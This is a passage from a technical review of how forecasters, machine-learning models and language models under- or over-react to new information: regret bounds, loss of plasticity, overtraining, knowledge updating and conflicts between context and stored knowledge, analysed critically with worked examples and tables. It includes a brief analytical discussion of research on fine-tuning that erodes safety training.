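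The coefficient can't show whether the forecasters lacked information. Suppose a forecaster knows the best forecast but dislikes changing what they tell clients, and so minimises the squared error plus *α* times the squared revision. The error then equals *α* times the revision plus an unpredictable part, which is the same equation. Coibion and Gorodnichenko acknowledge this problem, but they also found positive coefficients for consumers and for expectations implied by financial markets, where a reputation for consistency should matter less.

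Their estimates over time are good evidence that some rigidity is a sensible response to conditions, because they change much as a well-chosen gain would. Rigidity fell through the volatile 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983–84, and rose again as the economy became calmer. Forecasters also showed little rigidity just after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when the shock was clearly not noise.

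### Why an average can look rigid when its members are not

In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's model, the test detects rigidity in the average forecast even though every forecaster uses the best gain for what they know. Each is right to be cautious because they can't tell how much of their own signal is noise. Averaging the forecasts cancels that noise, but the average still responds too little to new data because each forecaster was cautious.

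*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2020) therefore applied the test to individual forecasts as well as to averages. It used 22 series of forecasts from two American surveys, each with about 40 forecasters at a time. The coefficient was positive in 17 of the 22 series for average forecasts but negative in 14 for individual forecasts. For nominal GDP, for example, it was 0.56 for the average forecasts and −0.22 for the individual ones.

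Individual forecasters can overreact to news even while their average forecast underreacts. Suppose the economy changes by 10 units and the best gain for each forecaster is 0.4, but they all use 0.6. Each one overreacts to their own signal, yet the average forecast moves by only 6 units, 4 short of the actual change. Bordalo and colleagues estimate that forecasters overreact to news by about 50%, as in this example.

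The individual results are less uniform than the main finding suggests. Even individual forecasters underreacted to new information when predicting unemployment and short-term interest rates. Fuhrer found that American consumers and professional forecasters in the United States and Europe also underreacted significantly in their individual responses.

A negative coefficient can also come from random slips in the forecasts. A slip upwards makes the revision larger and the error more negative, which looks like overreaction in the test. Bordalo and colleagues checked for this by comparing errors at one forecasting horizon with revisions at another, and still found overreaction.

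An average of several machine-learning models can respond too slowly to new data even when each model has the right gain. This can happen when the models learn from separate noisy data, and the user can then improve the average by moving it further in the direction of its last revision. If the models all see the same data, they share the same noise, and averaging them does not cause this slowness.

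### Do language models react too much or too little?

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) ran the error-on-revision test on Qwen3-32B, an open language model. They used artificial series in which each value was *ρ* times the previous one plus random noise, with *ρ* ranging from 0 (past values have no effect) to 1 (changes are permanent). They gave the model 40 values and asked it to forecast the next two, then revealed the next value and asked again. The revision is the difference between two forecasts of the same value, made one round apart.

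The coefficient was negative for every series, from −0.456 at *ρ* = 0 to −0.260 at *ρ* = 1, so the model was too reactive. Telling the model it was a sophisticated rational investor made almost no difference. An explicit warning against extrapolating recent trends changed these two coefficients to −0.438 and −0.150. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 30,000 examples with the correct forecasts. On new series of the same types, the coefficients were between −0.073 and −0.027, and none was significantly different from zero.

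Gao and colleagues conclude that overreaction is strongest when *ρ* is 0, as it is in people. But the coefficient is a poor measure of strength there, because past values are useless and the right forecast never changes. A model that instead forecasts *k* times the latest value at both horizons has a coefficient of exactly −0.5, whether *k* is 0.9 or 0.01. The measured −0.456 therefore shows that Qwen's forecasts changed when they should have stayed constant, but it indicates very little about how much they changed.

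Other models have done better on similar series. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) estimated the *ρ* implied by the forecasts of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The estimates were close to the true value for one-step-ahead forecasts, but the models' longer-term forecasts had biases like people's. An unbiased one-step forecast would pass the error-on-revision test, so Qwen's overreaction is probably not common to all language models.

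There is evidence that language models have the opposite fault, changing their forecasts too little, when the new data are news reports instead of numbers. In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025) matched yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website, with news articles to make 1,613 pairs. They asked each model for a probability before and after showing it the news, and compared the change with the change in the human forecast. The models' forecasts often moved in the right direction but much too little.

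This comparison does not reliably measure language models' gain, for several reasons. Yuan and colleagues tested only small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The change in the human forecast reflected everything that happened between the day the question was posted and the day of the article, whereas the model was given a single news item. One set of answers used a scale from 1 to 10, on which a small but correct change can be lost to rounding. However, the human forecast is an average, which may itself adjust too slowly, in which case the comparison understates the models' rigidity.

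### Why a larger update is not always a better one

A natural measure for language models is how far the forecast moves towards the truth as the evidence improves. In *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) show two ways this measure can mislead. They gave seven models 40 questions from the forecasting site Manifold, at four levels of evidence from none to a full briefing. The update slope is the average rise, per level of evidence, in the probability a model assigns to the correct answer.

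One problem is that a good starting forecast leaves little room to improve. If *a*₀ is the probability of the correct answer before any evidence and the forecast never moves backwards, the slope over four levels can't exceed

0.4 × (1 − *a*₀).

A model that starts at 50% can have a slope of up to 0.2, but one that starts at 90% can't exceed 0.04. The second model may look rigid only because it started out nearly right. Jenkins and Cardei suggest dividing each slope by its maximum, which makes models with different starting points easier to compare. But a model can reach the maximum only by becoming completely certain, which the evidence rarely justifies, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is rigid.

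The other problem is that the results depend on whether the writer of the evidence knows the outcomes. Another language model wrote the briefings, and in one version of the test it knew the outcomes but had instructions not to reveal them. With those briefings, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 52% to 69%. When the writer did not know the outcomes, it rose only to 57%. A check had found explicit hints in fewer than 2% of cases. Jenkins and Cardei can't tell whether the informed writer slanted the evidence or the uninformed one produced weaker evidence. In either case, most of the apparent responsiveness came from how the briefings were written. With the uninformed writer's briefings, the slopes were too small to rank the seven models.

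We can also test a model's updating without knowing any outcomes. A rational forecaster who expects to be more confident tomorrow should already be more confident today, so the starting belief should not predict the direction of the update. The *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how strongly it does by fitting a line to updates against starting beliefs. A positive slope means that beliefs tend to become more extreme in the direction they already lean, which the paper calls entrenchment. A rational forecaster would get a slope of zero, but so would a model that ignores all evidence, because its updates are all zero, so a good score needs to come with evidence that the model updates at all.

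### Guarantees without a model of the drift

The formula for the best gain requires *q*. The theory of online learning does not need it, and allows the data to change in any way. In each round *t*, a learner chooses a prediction *x*ₜ, then receives a loss function *f*ₜ and incurs the loss *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ). The aim is to bound the regret, which is the learner's total loss minus that of some comparator.

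**Static regret** compares the learner with the best single prediction in hindsight:

Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − min over *x* of Σ *f*ₜ(*x*).

**Dynamic regret** compares it with a sequence of predictions *u*₁ to *u*_T that may change:

Σ *f*ₜ(*x*ₜ) − Σ *f*ₜ(*u*ₜ).

Suppose the truth is 0 for the first half of *T* rounds and 1 for the second half, and the loss is the squared error. A model fixed at 0.5 loses 0.25 in every round, or *T*/4 in total. No other fixed prediction does better, so its static regret is zero. But a sequence that switches from 0 to 1 at the right time loses nothing, so the model's dynamic regret is *T*/4. For 1,000 rounds:

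| Model | Total loss | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.5 | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Starts at 0, gain of 0.1 | 5.3 | −244.7 | 5.3 |
| Starts at 0, repeats the last outcome | 1 | −249 | 1 |

The model was wrong by 0.5 in every round, but its static regret was zero, which looks like success. Lu and Hazan (2023) say in *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization* that ordinary regret "incentivizes static behavior" for this reason.

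Dynamic regret depends on the choice of comparator. Repeating the last outcome does best here only because there is no noise. With noisy data, a comparator that matched every observation would have zero loss, so even a model with the best gain would seem to do badly. Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018), in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments*, warn that trying to match such a comparator leads to overfitting. In the booking example, the sensible comparator is the sequence of true shares.

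No learner can keep dynamic regret low if the comparator can jump about freely, so the guarantees depend on its **path length**, the total distance it moves:

*P* = Σ |*u*ₜ − *u*ₜ₋₁|, summed from *t* = 2 to *T*.

In the example the comparator moves once, from 0 to 1, and *P* is 1.

The standard learning method is online gradient descent. After each round, it moves the prediction in the direction that would have reduced the loss, by an amount that depends on a step size *η*. With squared loss, this is the tracking model again, with a gain of 2*η*. Zhang, Lu and Zhou give the following bound, where *D* is the width of the allowed range and *G* is the steepest slope of the loss:

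dynamic regret ≤ 7*D*²/(4*η*) + *DP*/*η* + *ηTG*²/2.

The first two terms are the penalty for moving too slowly and shrink as the step size grows. The third is the penalty for reacting to each round and grows with the step size. This is the same trade-off as before, but without any assumption about how the noise or drift behaves.

If the step size is proportional to 1/√*T*, regret is at most of the order of √*T*(1 + *P*). Zhang, Lu and Zhou also prove a lower bound, showing that for any method there are cases in which regret is at least of the order of √(*T*(1 + *P*)). The gap between the two bounds can be large. With 10,000 rounds and a path length of 99, the upper bound is of the order of 10,000, or one unit of loss per round, which guarantees almost nothing. The lower bound is of the order of 1,000, or 0.1 per round.

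A step size proportional to √((1 + *P*)/*T*) would close the gap, but the learner would have to know in advance how much the world was going to change. Zhang, Lu and Zhou solve this with a method called Ader:

1. It runs several copies of online gradient descent at once, each with twice the step size of the one before.
2. Its own prediction is a weighted average of theirs.
3. After each round, it reduces the weights of the copies with larger losses relative to the others.

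For 10,000 rounds it needs only eight copies, and its regret is O(√(*T*(1 + *P*))), which matches the lower bound. A company that doesn't know how fast its customers' habits change could similarly run booking models with different gains and give more weight to those that have forecast well. The guarantee assumes that the loss is known after every round, but the company has to wait 30 days for each outcome.

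A model can have low total regret and still do badly for a month. **Adaptive regret** is the largest static regret over any unbroken stretch of rounds. For the model fixed at 0.5, the worst stretch is either half of the period, when a fixed prediction of 0 or 1 would have had no loss, so its adaptive regret is *T*/8. *Minimizing Dynamic Regret and Adaptive Regret Simultaneously* (Zhang, Lu and Yang, 2020) describes dynamic regret as a global view of performance and adaptive regret as a local one. It presents methods that keep both low, again by combining many copies of a simple learner, this time covering stretches of different lengths. For a stretch of *τ* rounds, the regret is at most of the order of √(*τ* log *T*), so the guarantee remains useful for short stretches.

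Each copy takes computing power to run. Earlier methods needed a number of copies proportional to log *T*. Lu and Hazan reduced this to log log *T*, but with a somewhat weaker guarantee for each stretch. For a million rounds, log *T* is about 20 and log log *T* is about 4, using base-2 logarithms.

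## Why can a retrained model keep its old patterns?

Retraining a model on new data doesn't always change its predictions by much. Old data may outweigh the new data in the training set, the network may have become harder to train, or a language model may store a new fact but fail to use it when it is relevant.

### When old data outweigh new data

A model trained on several years of data learns something close to their average, as the booking model did when it settled on a share of 50%. The length of the training window therefore affects the answer. Suppose a college's retention rate, the share of first-year students who come back the next autumn, was 50% up to 2017 and has been 60% since 2018. The college wants to predict the rate for 2021 from a window of *W* years ending in 2020. If *c* of those years come after the change, the estimate will on average be

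new rate + (1 − *c*/*W*) × (old rate − new rate).

The estimate also varies by chance, and more so with fewer students. The last two columns combine both sources of error:

| Window | Average estimate | Typical error, 100 students a year | Typical error, 10,000 students a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 only | 60% | 4.9 points | 0.5 points |
| 2018–2020 | 60% | 2.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 2016–2020 | 56% | 4.6 points | 4.0 points |
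| 2010–2020 | 52.7% | 7.4 points | 7.3 points |

The small college does slightly better with a five-year window that includes two outdated years than with one year of current data. For the large college, the same two outdated years make the error eight times as large.

Researchers can measure this effect on real data by fixing the test period and extending the training window backwards. *When the Past Misleads* (Yao, Tang and colleagues, 2025) did this with the records of 1,307,789 students who entered 23 community colleges in a southern US state between 2010 and 2021. The study trained models to predict which students would return for a second year, and tested them on students who entered in 2021. Adding older years of training data made little difference at some colleges and helped modestly at others. At the rest, performance improved at first and then got worse.

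The study may understate the problem because it measured performance with AUROC, which is unaffected by errors that leave the ranking of students unchanged. It may also overstate the problem because its only test year was 2021, during the pandemic, when old data may have been less useful than usual.

Yao and colleagues also simulated 50 periods of data. A longer window did no harm when only the inputs drifted, but it lowered performance when the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. If the relation changed for only one of two groups, a longer window made predictions worse for that group and better for the other.

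The evidence from the colleges is less clear. Across all the training sets, a changed relation had no significant link with performance. When the researchers divided the sets into thirds by size, they found a clear harmful effect in the largest third. This fits the table above, where chance variation obscures less of the error at the large college. But they made the split after finding no overall effect, so the result needs confirming on other data.

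### Starting from the old weights

A company can retrain a neural network from random weights or continue from its existing weights, which is called a warm start. A warm start uses less computation, but it can produce a worse model even when the data have not changed.

Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, randomly split sets of labelled images in half. They trained a network on one half until it stopped improving, then on all the images, and compared it with a network trained on all the images from random weights. Both networks ended up with the same training data, so any difference between them could not be due to one having a larger share of old data.

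The table shows their accuracy on other images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. SGD and Adam are two standard training algorithms.

| Model | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (a deep network), SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5% | 39.6% |

Both ResNets fitted their training images equally well, so the gap between them did not show in the training loss. Logistic regression was barely affected, probably because its loss has a single lowest point that training can reach from any start. A few passes through the first half of the images were enough to harm the ResNet. Some settings closed the gap, but training then took about as long as it would have from random weights.

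Ash and Adams found a simple remedy called shrink and perturb. Before each round of retraining, it multiplies every weight by a number between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise. This keeps much of what the network has learned but makes the network easier to change.

### Networks that gradually stop learning

Warm-starting experiments usually involve one or a few rounds of retraining. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of tasks in a row. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of object types from the ImageNet collection, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally hard on average, so a steady fall in accuracy on new tasks would show that the network was losing its ability to learn.

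Dohare and colleagues' networks got up to 88% of test images right on the early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, which can only add up weighted inputs. Dohare and colleagues call this decline loss of plasticity, and it happened with many network designs and training settings.

In another experiment, Dohare and colleagues gave a network five new categories of image at a time until it had 100. Accuracy naturally falls as the number of categories grows, so they compared the network with one retrained from random weights on the same categories. The continually trained network was better at first, fell behind after 40 categories, and finished with 5% lower accuracy. The early advantage seems to contradict Ash and Adams, who saw harm almost immediately. The results differ possibly because Dohare and colleagues used learning-rate schedules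 and randomly altered copies of the images, both standard techniques that Ash and Adams left out.

The gap in accuracy from a freshly initialised network is the most direct measure of lost plasticity. Two other measures look for possible causes inside the network:

- **Inactive units** are artificial neurons that hardly ever respond to an input. In the experiment with 100 categories, this meant units that were active less than 1% of the time.
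- **Effective rank** estimates how many different patterns of activity a layer produces. One common version is exp(−Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ), where *p*ᵢ is the share of the layer's activity that lies along the *i*th independent direction (technically, each singular value divided by their sum). Four equally strong directions give a rank of 4. If one has 97% and the others 1% each, the rank is about 1.2.

As the networks lost plasticity, more of their units became inactive and their stable rank, a closely related measure, fell. Penalising large weights helped in many cases, as did shrink and perturb. Continual backpropagation, which resets a tiny fraction of little-used units to random weights at each step, worked best. In the ImageNet test, all three seemed to preserve plasticity indefinitely. A company that always retrains from random weights avoids the problem, but for a large language model that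 can cost millions of dollars each time.

### Do language models lose plasticity?

Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 to 314 million parameters (not counting those that represent the vocabulary) on eight languages in turn, switching every 5 billion tokens (pieces of text). After every cycle of eight languages, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy, so the main model never learned Vietnamese.

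Every model eventually got slower at learning Vietnamese. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and one with 83 million parameters began to decline after the seventh. The largest improved by more than 1.5% at first, presumably because the other languages helped. Each model was compared with itself after one cycle, so a declining model may still learn Vietnamese faster than an untrained one would.

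The researchers estimated when the decline starts as

*T* = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × *P*^0.8269,

where *P* is the number of parameters and *T* is the number of 5-billion-token blocks. Doubling the size of the model delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. For a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a start after 1.8 trillion tokens. For one with 8 billion it predicts about 10 trillion, and Meta trained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion. That prediction is for a model 25 times larger than any in the experiment, and the formula rests on just eight models, two of which fit it poorly. The effect was also small enough for differences between languages to hide it at times.

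Three of the smaller models also declined when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the decline did not require abrupt changes of language. However, one of the three took 475 billion tokens instead of 320 billion to become slower than at its first test.

The internal measures did not reliably track the loss of plasticity. The 12-million-parameter model had the worst loss, but its share of inactive units stopped rising after the fifth cycle. Growing weights are a common explanation for loss of plasticity, but in the 106-million-parameter model the average weight shrank for 12 cycles after the decline began. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) suggest another internal measure, the range of stored memories a model draws on. They found that this range narrows as pretraining (the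 long initial training on general text) goes on, and that models get worse at both acquiring and retaining new knowledge.

### Longer pretraining can make models too easy to change

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned in the same way to follow instructions, the longer-trained version was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a reasoning test. A 7-billion-parameter model showed no such effect up to 3 trillion tokens.

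More pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune, and the cause seems to be that its abilities are easier to damage, which is nearly the opposite of rigidity. When researchers added the same amount of random noise to the weights of small models, the ones with more pretraining lost more of their abilities. Fine-tuning also changes the weights, and it damaged the longer-trained models more. A smaller learning rate limited the damage but could also prevent the model from learning the new task well.

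Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat this result as loss of plasticity and note that it fits their prediction for a model with a billion parameters. The match is weaker support than it appears, because much of what OLMo-1B lost was old ability, while their test measured how fast a model learns something new.

A follow-up paper, *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026), attributes the problem to the usual practice of lowering the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. This leaves the model at a point where small changes to its weights raise the loss steeply. The paper describes overtrained models as "more prone to learning new and forgetting old features". *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) argues for not lowering the learning rate, and its experiments include billion-parameter models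 trained on 2 trillion tokens.

The learning rate may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered it to zero for all their small models, and the ones with more pretraining were still more fragile. But the longer runs also spent more steps at low learning rates, so the experiment doesn't rule out the learning rate as the whole explanation.

### Does fine-tuned behaviour spring back?

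Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that language models are "elastic", meaning that pretraining shapes them so strongly that they resist fine-tuning, and later training easily undoes fine-tuning's effects. Their mathematical argument treats all the training data as one pool, in which a small fine-tuning set counts for much less than a huge pretraining set. The same reasoning applies to the college's training window. In practice, though, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, and networks tend to forget earlier data, so the order of training also matters.

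To test for resistance, researchers fine-tuned a model in three stages and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on answers written by later ones (forwards), and later copies on answers written by earlier ones (backwards). Training loss was lower backwards in all 27 comparisons, but the size of the gap varied. For Llama-2-7B on one dataset, the loss was 0.159 backwards and 0.202 forwards, while in another comparison the losses were 0.1719 and 0.1721.

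The two directions used different text, so the loss may have been lower in one because the earlier copies wrote more predictable answers, rather than because the model was easier to change. Subtracting each answer's loss under the copy that wrote it would help separate the two explanations.

The test for springing back is more persuasive. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer, but their safety scores fell faster and ended up lower. The researchers found the same pattern with positive and negative film reviews. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

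These results don't prove that anything pulls the model back towards pretraining. The second round of training explicitly taught the opposite behaviour, so a model could become unsafe just by learning from it. The effect of more pretraining could also come from the fragility that Springer and colleagues found, which would make any new training change a model faster. Fine-tuning on unrelated text would be a better test, because those examples wouldn't teach the old behaviour. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) still adopts the idea of a pull towards pretraining and extends it to individual training examples.

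### Facts a model can recite but doesn't use

A model may store a new fact during training but still not apply it. In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) built the KUP benchmark to test this. They invented changes to 1,000 real people, companies, events and other subjects, and had GPT-4o write five news articles about each change. They then trained two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on these articles mixed with real news.

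The direct test was multiple choice. In one version, the options were the new fact and three false alternatives, and in another they included the old fact. In the indirect test, the models had to give a list in response to a question that didn't name the subject. In one invented change, the Edinburgh International Science Festival gives up all private sponsorship. The indirect question is which events the investment firm Baillie Gifford still sponsors, and a model that lists the festival is still using the old fact. For this test, Li and Goyal chose subjects on which both models had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly.

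The results for Llama were as follows. In every case the model wrote down what it remembered before answering.

| Training method | Direct: new fact | Direct: old fact | Indirect: new fact | Indirect: old fact | Indirect: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles only | 17.3% | 67.2% | 0.5% | 84.8% | 14.7% |
| Articles plus rewritten versions | 19.7% | 66.1% | 0.3% | 77.7% | 22.0% |
| Memory-conditioned training | 45.1% | 45.4% | 0.8% | 83.2% | 16.0% |

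Li and Goyal's own method, memory-conditioned training, puts text the model has already written about the subject in front of each article, so that the model learns the new fact alongside what it already associates with the subject. This more than doubled the share of direct questions that Llama answered with the new fact, but hardly changed the share for indirect questions.

The paper's headline figure is that trained models score below 2% on the indirect test, although one method reached 3.0% with Mistral. This figure is too harsh because a correct list of Baillie Gifford's events could leave out the festival without mentioning that its sponsorship had ended, and would then count as "neither". The share of answers that used the old fact is a better measure of failure, and at about 80% it is still very high.

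The indirect test has only 60 questions, too few to rank the training methods reliably. Phukan, Goyal and Pruthi (2026) also point out in *BLINDTOCHANGE* that the questions are handwritten and the events are invented. Larger models might do better.

The models' loss on the news articles was no lower when they answered the related questions correctly than when they answered incorrectly. A developer therefore can't tell from the training loss whether an update has worked, and needs to test the model on questions that depend on the new fact as well as questions about the fact itself. When Li and Goyal put the relevant passages in the prompt instead of training the models on them, the models used the new fact in about 70% of their answers to indirect questions.

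### Forgetting what is still true

Stronger training on new data can make a model forget things that have not changed. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, proposed separate measures for failing to learn and failing to remember. Let *a*(*k*, *j*) be the accuracy on task *j* after training on tasks 1 to *k*. Then

forgetting of an earlier task *j* = max over *l* < *k* of *a*(*l*, *j*) − *a*(*k*, *j*),

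intransigence on task *k* = *a**(*k*) − *a*(*k*, *k*),

where *a**(*k*) is the accuracy of a reference model trained on the data from all *k* tasks together. Forgetting is the fall from the model's best past accuracy on an old task. Intransigence is how far it falls short of the reference model on the newest one.

Suppose two models both start with 90% accuracy on an old task and then train on a new one, for which the reference accuracy is also 90%:

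| Model | Old task afterwards | New task | Average | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88% | 60% | 74% | 2 points | 30 points |
| B | 60% | 88% | 74% | 30 points | 2 points |

Models A and B have the same average score, although A has barely learned the new task and B has lost much of the old one. A would look excellent if only forgetting were reported, as would B if only new-task performance were. Even a frozen model would get a perfect score for forgetting.

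In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) measured this balance at a realistic scale. They trained 3-billion-parameter language models on 114 collections of web pages in chronological order, from May 2013 to July 2024. The reference models were retrained from random weights about every two years, on all the pages available by then.

Models trained only on each new collection did well on current pages but forgot much of the older ones. Two techniques designed to limit changes to the model did not prevent the forgetting. Replay, which mixes old pages into the new training data, worked much better. With replay and a learning rate that fell gradually over the years, the models nearly matched the reference models overall while using 2.6 times less computing.

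Too much replay lets old data outweigh new again. One model gave equal weight to every collection so far, so by the hundredth collection only 1% of its training text was new. It did significantly worse on current pages than a model that always used half new and half old text.

The best mixture also depends on the subject. Replay helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a relatively stable software library, but hurt performance on PyTorch, which changes quickly.

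A test of forgetting should also leave out facts that are no longer true, since the update may have been meant to remove them. Li and colleagues allow for this in their Wikipedia test by scoring changed and unchanged facts separately.

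## Does a language model follow evidence that contradicts what it learned?

Li and Goyal's models used a new fact far more often when it was in the prompt than after training on it, but about 30% of their answers still left it out. To study such failures, researchers usually run a three-step experiment:

1. They ask a question without any supporting text and record the model's answer.
2. They ask it again with a text that contradicts that answer.
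3. They record whether the model keeps its answer, switches to the one in the text, or gives another answer.

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took passages that contained the right answer and swapped it for another name. Their measure was the memorisation ratio,

memorisation ratio = kept / (kept + switched),

which leaves out answers that match neither name. If a model keeps 40 answers, switches 50 and gives ten others, the ratio is 40/90 = 0.44. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* uses the mirror image, the context-following rate, which is switched / (kept + switched), or 0.56 here.

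Both ratios miss any movement too small to change the answer. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, measure the shift in the model's probabilities instead. The persuasion score of a text *c* for a question *q* is

Σ *p*(*a*|*c*, *q*) log₂ [*p*(*a*|*c*, *q*) / *p*(*a*|*q*)], summed over the possible answers *a*,

where *p*(*a*|*q*) is the probability of answer *a* averaged over all the texts in the test. The susceptibility score of a question is its average persuasion score over those texts. Suppose half of the texts say that the capital of France is Paris and half say that it is London. A model that always repeats the text has a susceptibility of 1 bit, and one that always answers "Paris" has a susceptibility of zero. If the model gives the text's answer a probability of 80% each time, the score is 0.28 bits.

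None of these measures takes into account whether the text is true.

### Why false claims are not enough

Suppose researchers give two models 100 true updates that each correct an outdated answer, and 100 false claims that each contradict a right answer.

| Model | True updates adopted | False claims adopted | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| B | 85 | 15 | 170 |

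Measuring rigidity requires testing a model on both true updates and false claims. In a test that used only false claims, B would look more stubborn than A because it would keep its answer 85% of the time and A 40%, even though B also adopts more of the true updates. In a test that used only true updates, a model that believed every text would get a perfect score. The gap between the rates at which a model adopts true updates and false claims, 70 points for B and zero for A, indicates how well it distinguishes true texts from false ones.

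The best behaviour also depends on how often the texts are true. Model B answers 85% of these questions correctly, regardless of how many of the texts are true. A model that always follows the text answers correctly whenever the text is true, so it would do better than B if more than 85% of the contradicting texts were true.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, measured both rates:

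Stubborn Rate = P(final answer right | first answer right, false text),

Persuasion Rate = P(final answer right | first answer wrong, true text).

A high score is good on both, despite the name of the first. Model B would score 85% on each, and model A would score 40% and 60%. These are some of the results in English:

| Model | Questions | Stubborn Rate | Persuasion Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | PopQA | 10.2% | 79.5% |
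| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PopQA | 10.2% | 76.1% |
| Qwen3-80B | PopQA | 17.8% | 78.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | StrategyQA | 39.3% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | StrategyQA | 21.0% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3-80B | StrategyQA | 51.4% | 73.8% |

PopQA is a set of questions about simple facts, such as who directed a film. The models gave up more than 80% of their right answers after reading one false text and corrected just under 80% of their wrong answers after reading a true one, so they barely distinguished true texts from false ones. However, the researchers had prompted the models to answer from the text and turned off their step-by-step reasoning. Average Stubborn Rates on PopQA varied little by test language, from 10.7% in Afrikaans to 16.4% in Chinese.

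On StrategyQA, a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps to work out, Qwen resisted false texts better than Gemini but adopted fewer true ones. At these rates, Gemini would give more right answers than Qwen if over 63% of the contradicting texts were true, and fewer otherwise.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models resist evidence more when a question involves reasoning. That may be so, but the two sets of questions differ in other ways. The PopQA texts were based on Wikipedia, whereas a language model wrote the StrategyQA texts. StrategyQA questions are also true-or-false, so a model that guessed at random would have a Stubborn Rate of 50%.

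### The 47% result for a commercial model

*Quantifying Prior Dominance in RAG Systems* (Or, 2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini kept its stored answer in 47.1% of conflicts. (The similarity to Longpre and colleagues' 47% is a coincidence.) This is far higher than the 10.2% for the same model in the table above. Much of the difference probably comes from how Or counted.

Or's main measure, Normalized Context Utilization, is based on the probability that a model gives to the right answer. If the answer has *k* tokens, the model's uncertainty about it is

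*S* = −(1/*k*) Σ log P(token *i*),

and the measure is the fraction of this uncertainty that a true text removes:

NCU = (*S* without the text − *S* with the text) / *S* without the text,

limited to the range from 0 to 1. (Or adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) If a text raises the probability of a one-token answer from 0.1 to 0.8, *S* falls from 2.30 to 0.22 and the NCU is 0.90. If the probability rises from 0.95 to 0.97, the NCU is only 0.41, although the model had very little left to learn. This may be part of the reason why GPT-4o-mini had the lowest average NCU of the four models, 0.78, even though it answered the most questions correctly without a text.

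The 47.1% comes from a separate test with false texts, in which Or replaced the right answer in each text with an invented name. The model counted as keeping its answer if the original answer's average token probability was still above 0.05. A model can pass that threshold without giving the answer. Suppose the original answer is "Christopher Nolan", with one token for each name. The model gives "Christopher" a probability of 0.003, and "Nolan" a probability of 0.95 once "Christopher" is in place. Averaging the logarithms, as Or does, gives a probability of about 0.053, so the model counts as keeping the answer, although it would start to write it only three times in 1,000.

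The design has other limits. A program generated the replacement names, and Or acknowledges that the larger models may have recognised the names as fake, in which case they were right to resist. Answers were limited to five tokens, which left no room to reason or to point out the conflict. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

GPT-4o-mini doesn't seem especially rigid in Or's own results with true texts. By the same threshold, it had the right answer to 62.0% of questions without a text and 90.1% with a true one. It therefore gained about three-quarters of the answers it had lacked, close to its Persuasion Rate of 79.5% in Zhao and colleagues' test.

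### What makes a model keep its answer?

How the researcher sets up the conversation can matter more than which model is in it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* tested five models with false one-sentence claims about 450 subjects from PopQA, such as the wrong director for a film. In the first condition, the model saw only the claim and the question. In the second, it answered the question first and then received the claim with the words "New source disagrees." A third condition used 100 of the subjects and told the model to rely on its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model adopted the false claim:

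| Model | Claim alone | After answering: obscure subjects | After answering: well-known subjects | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |
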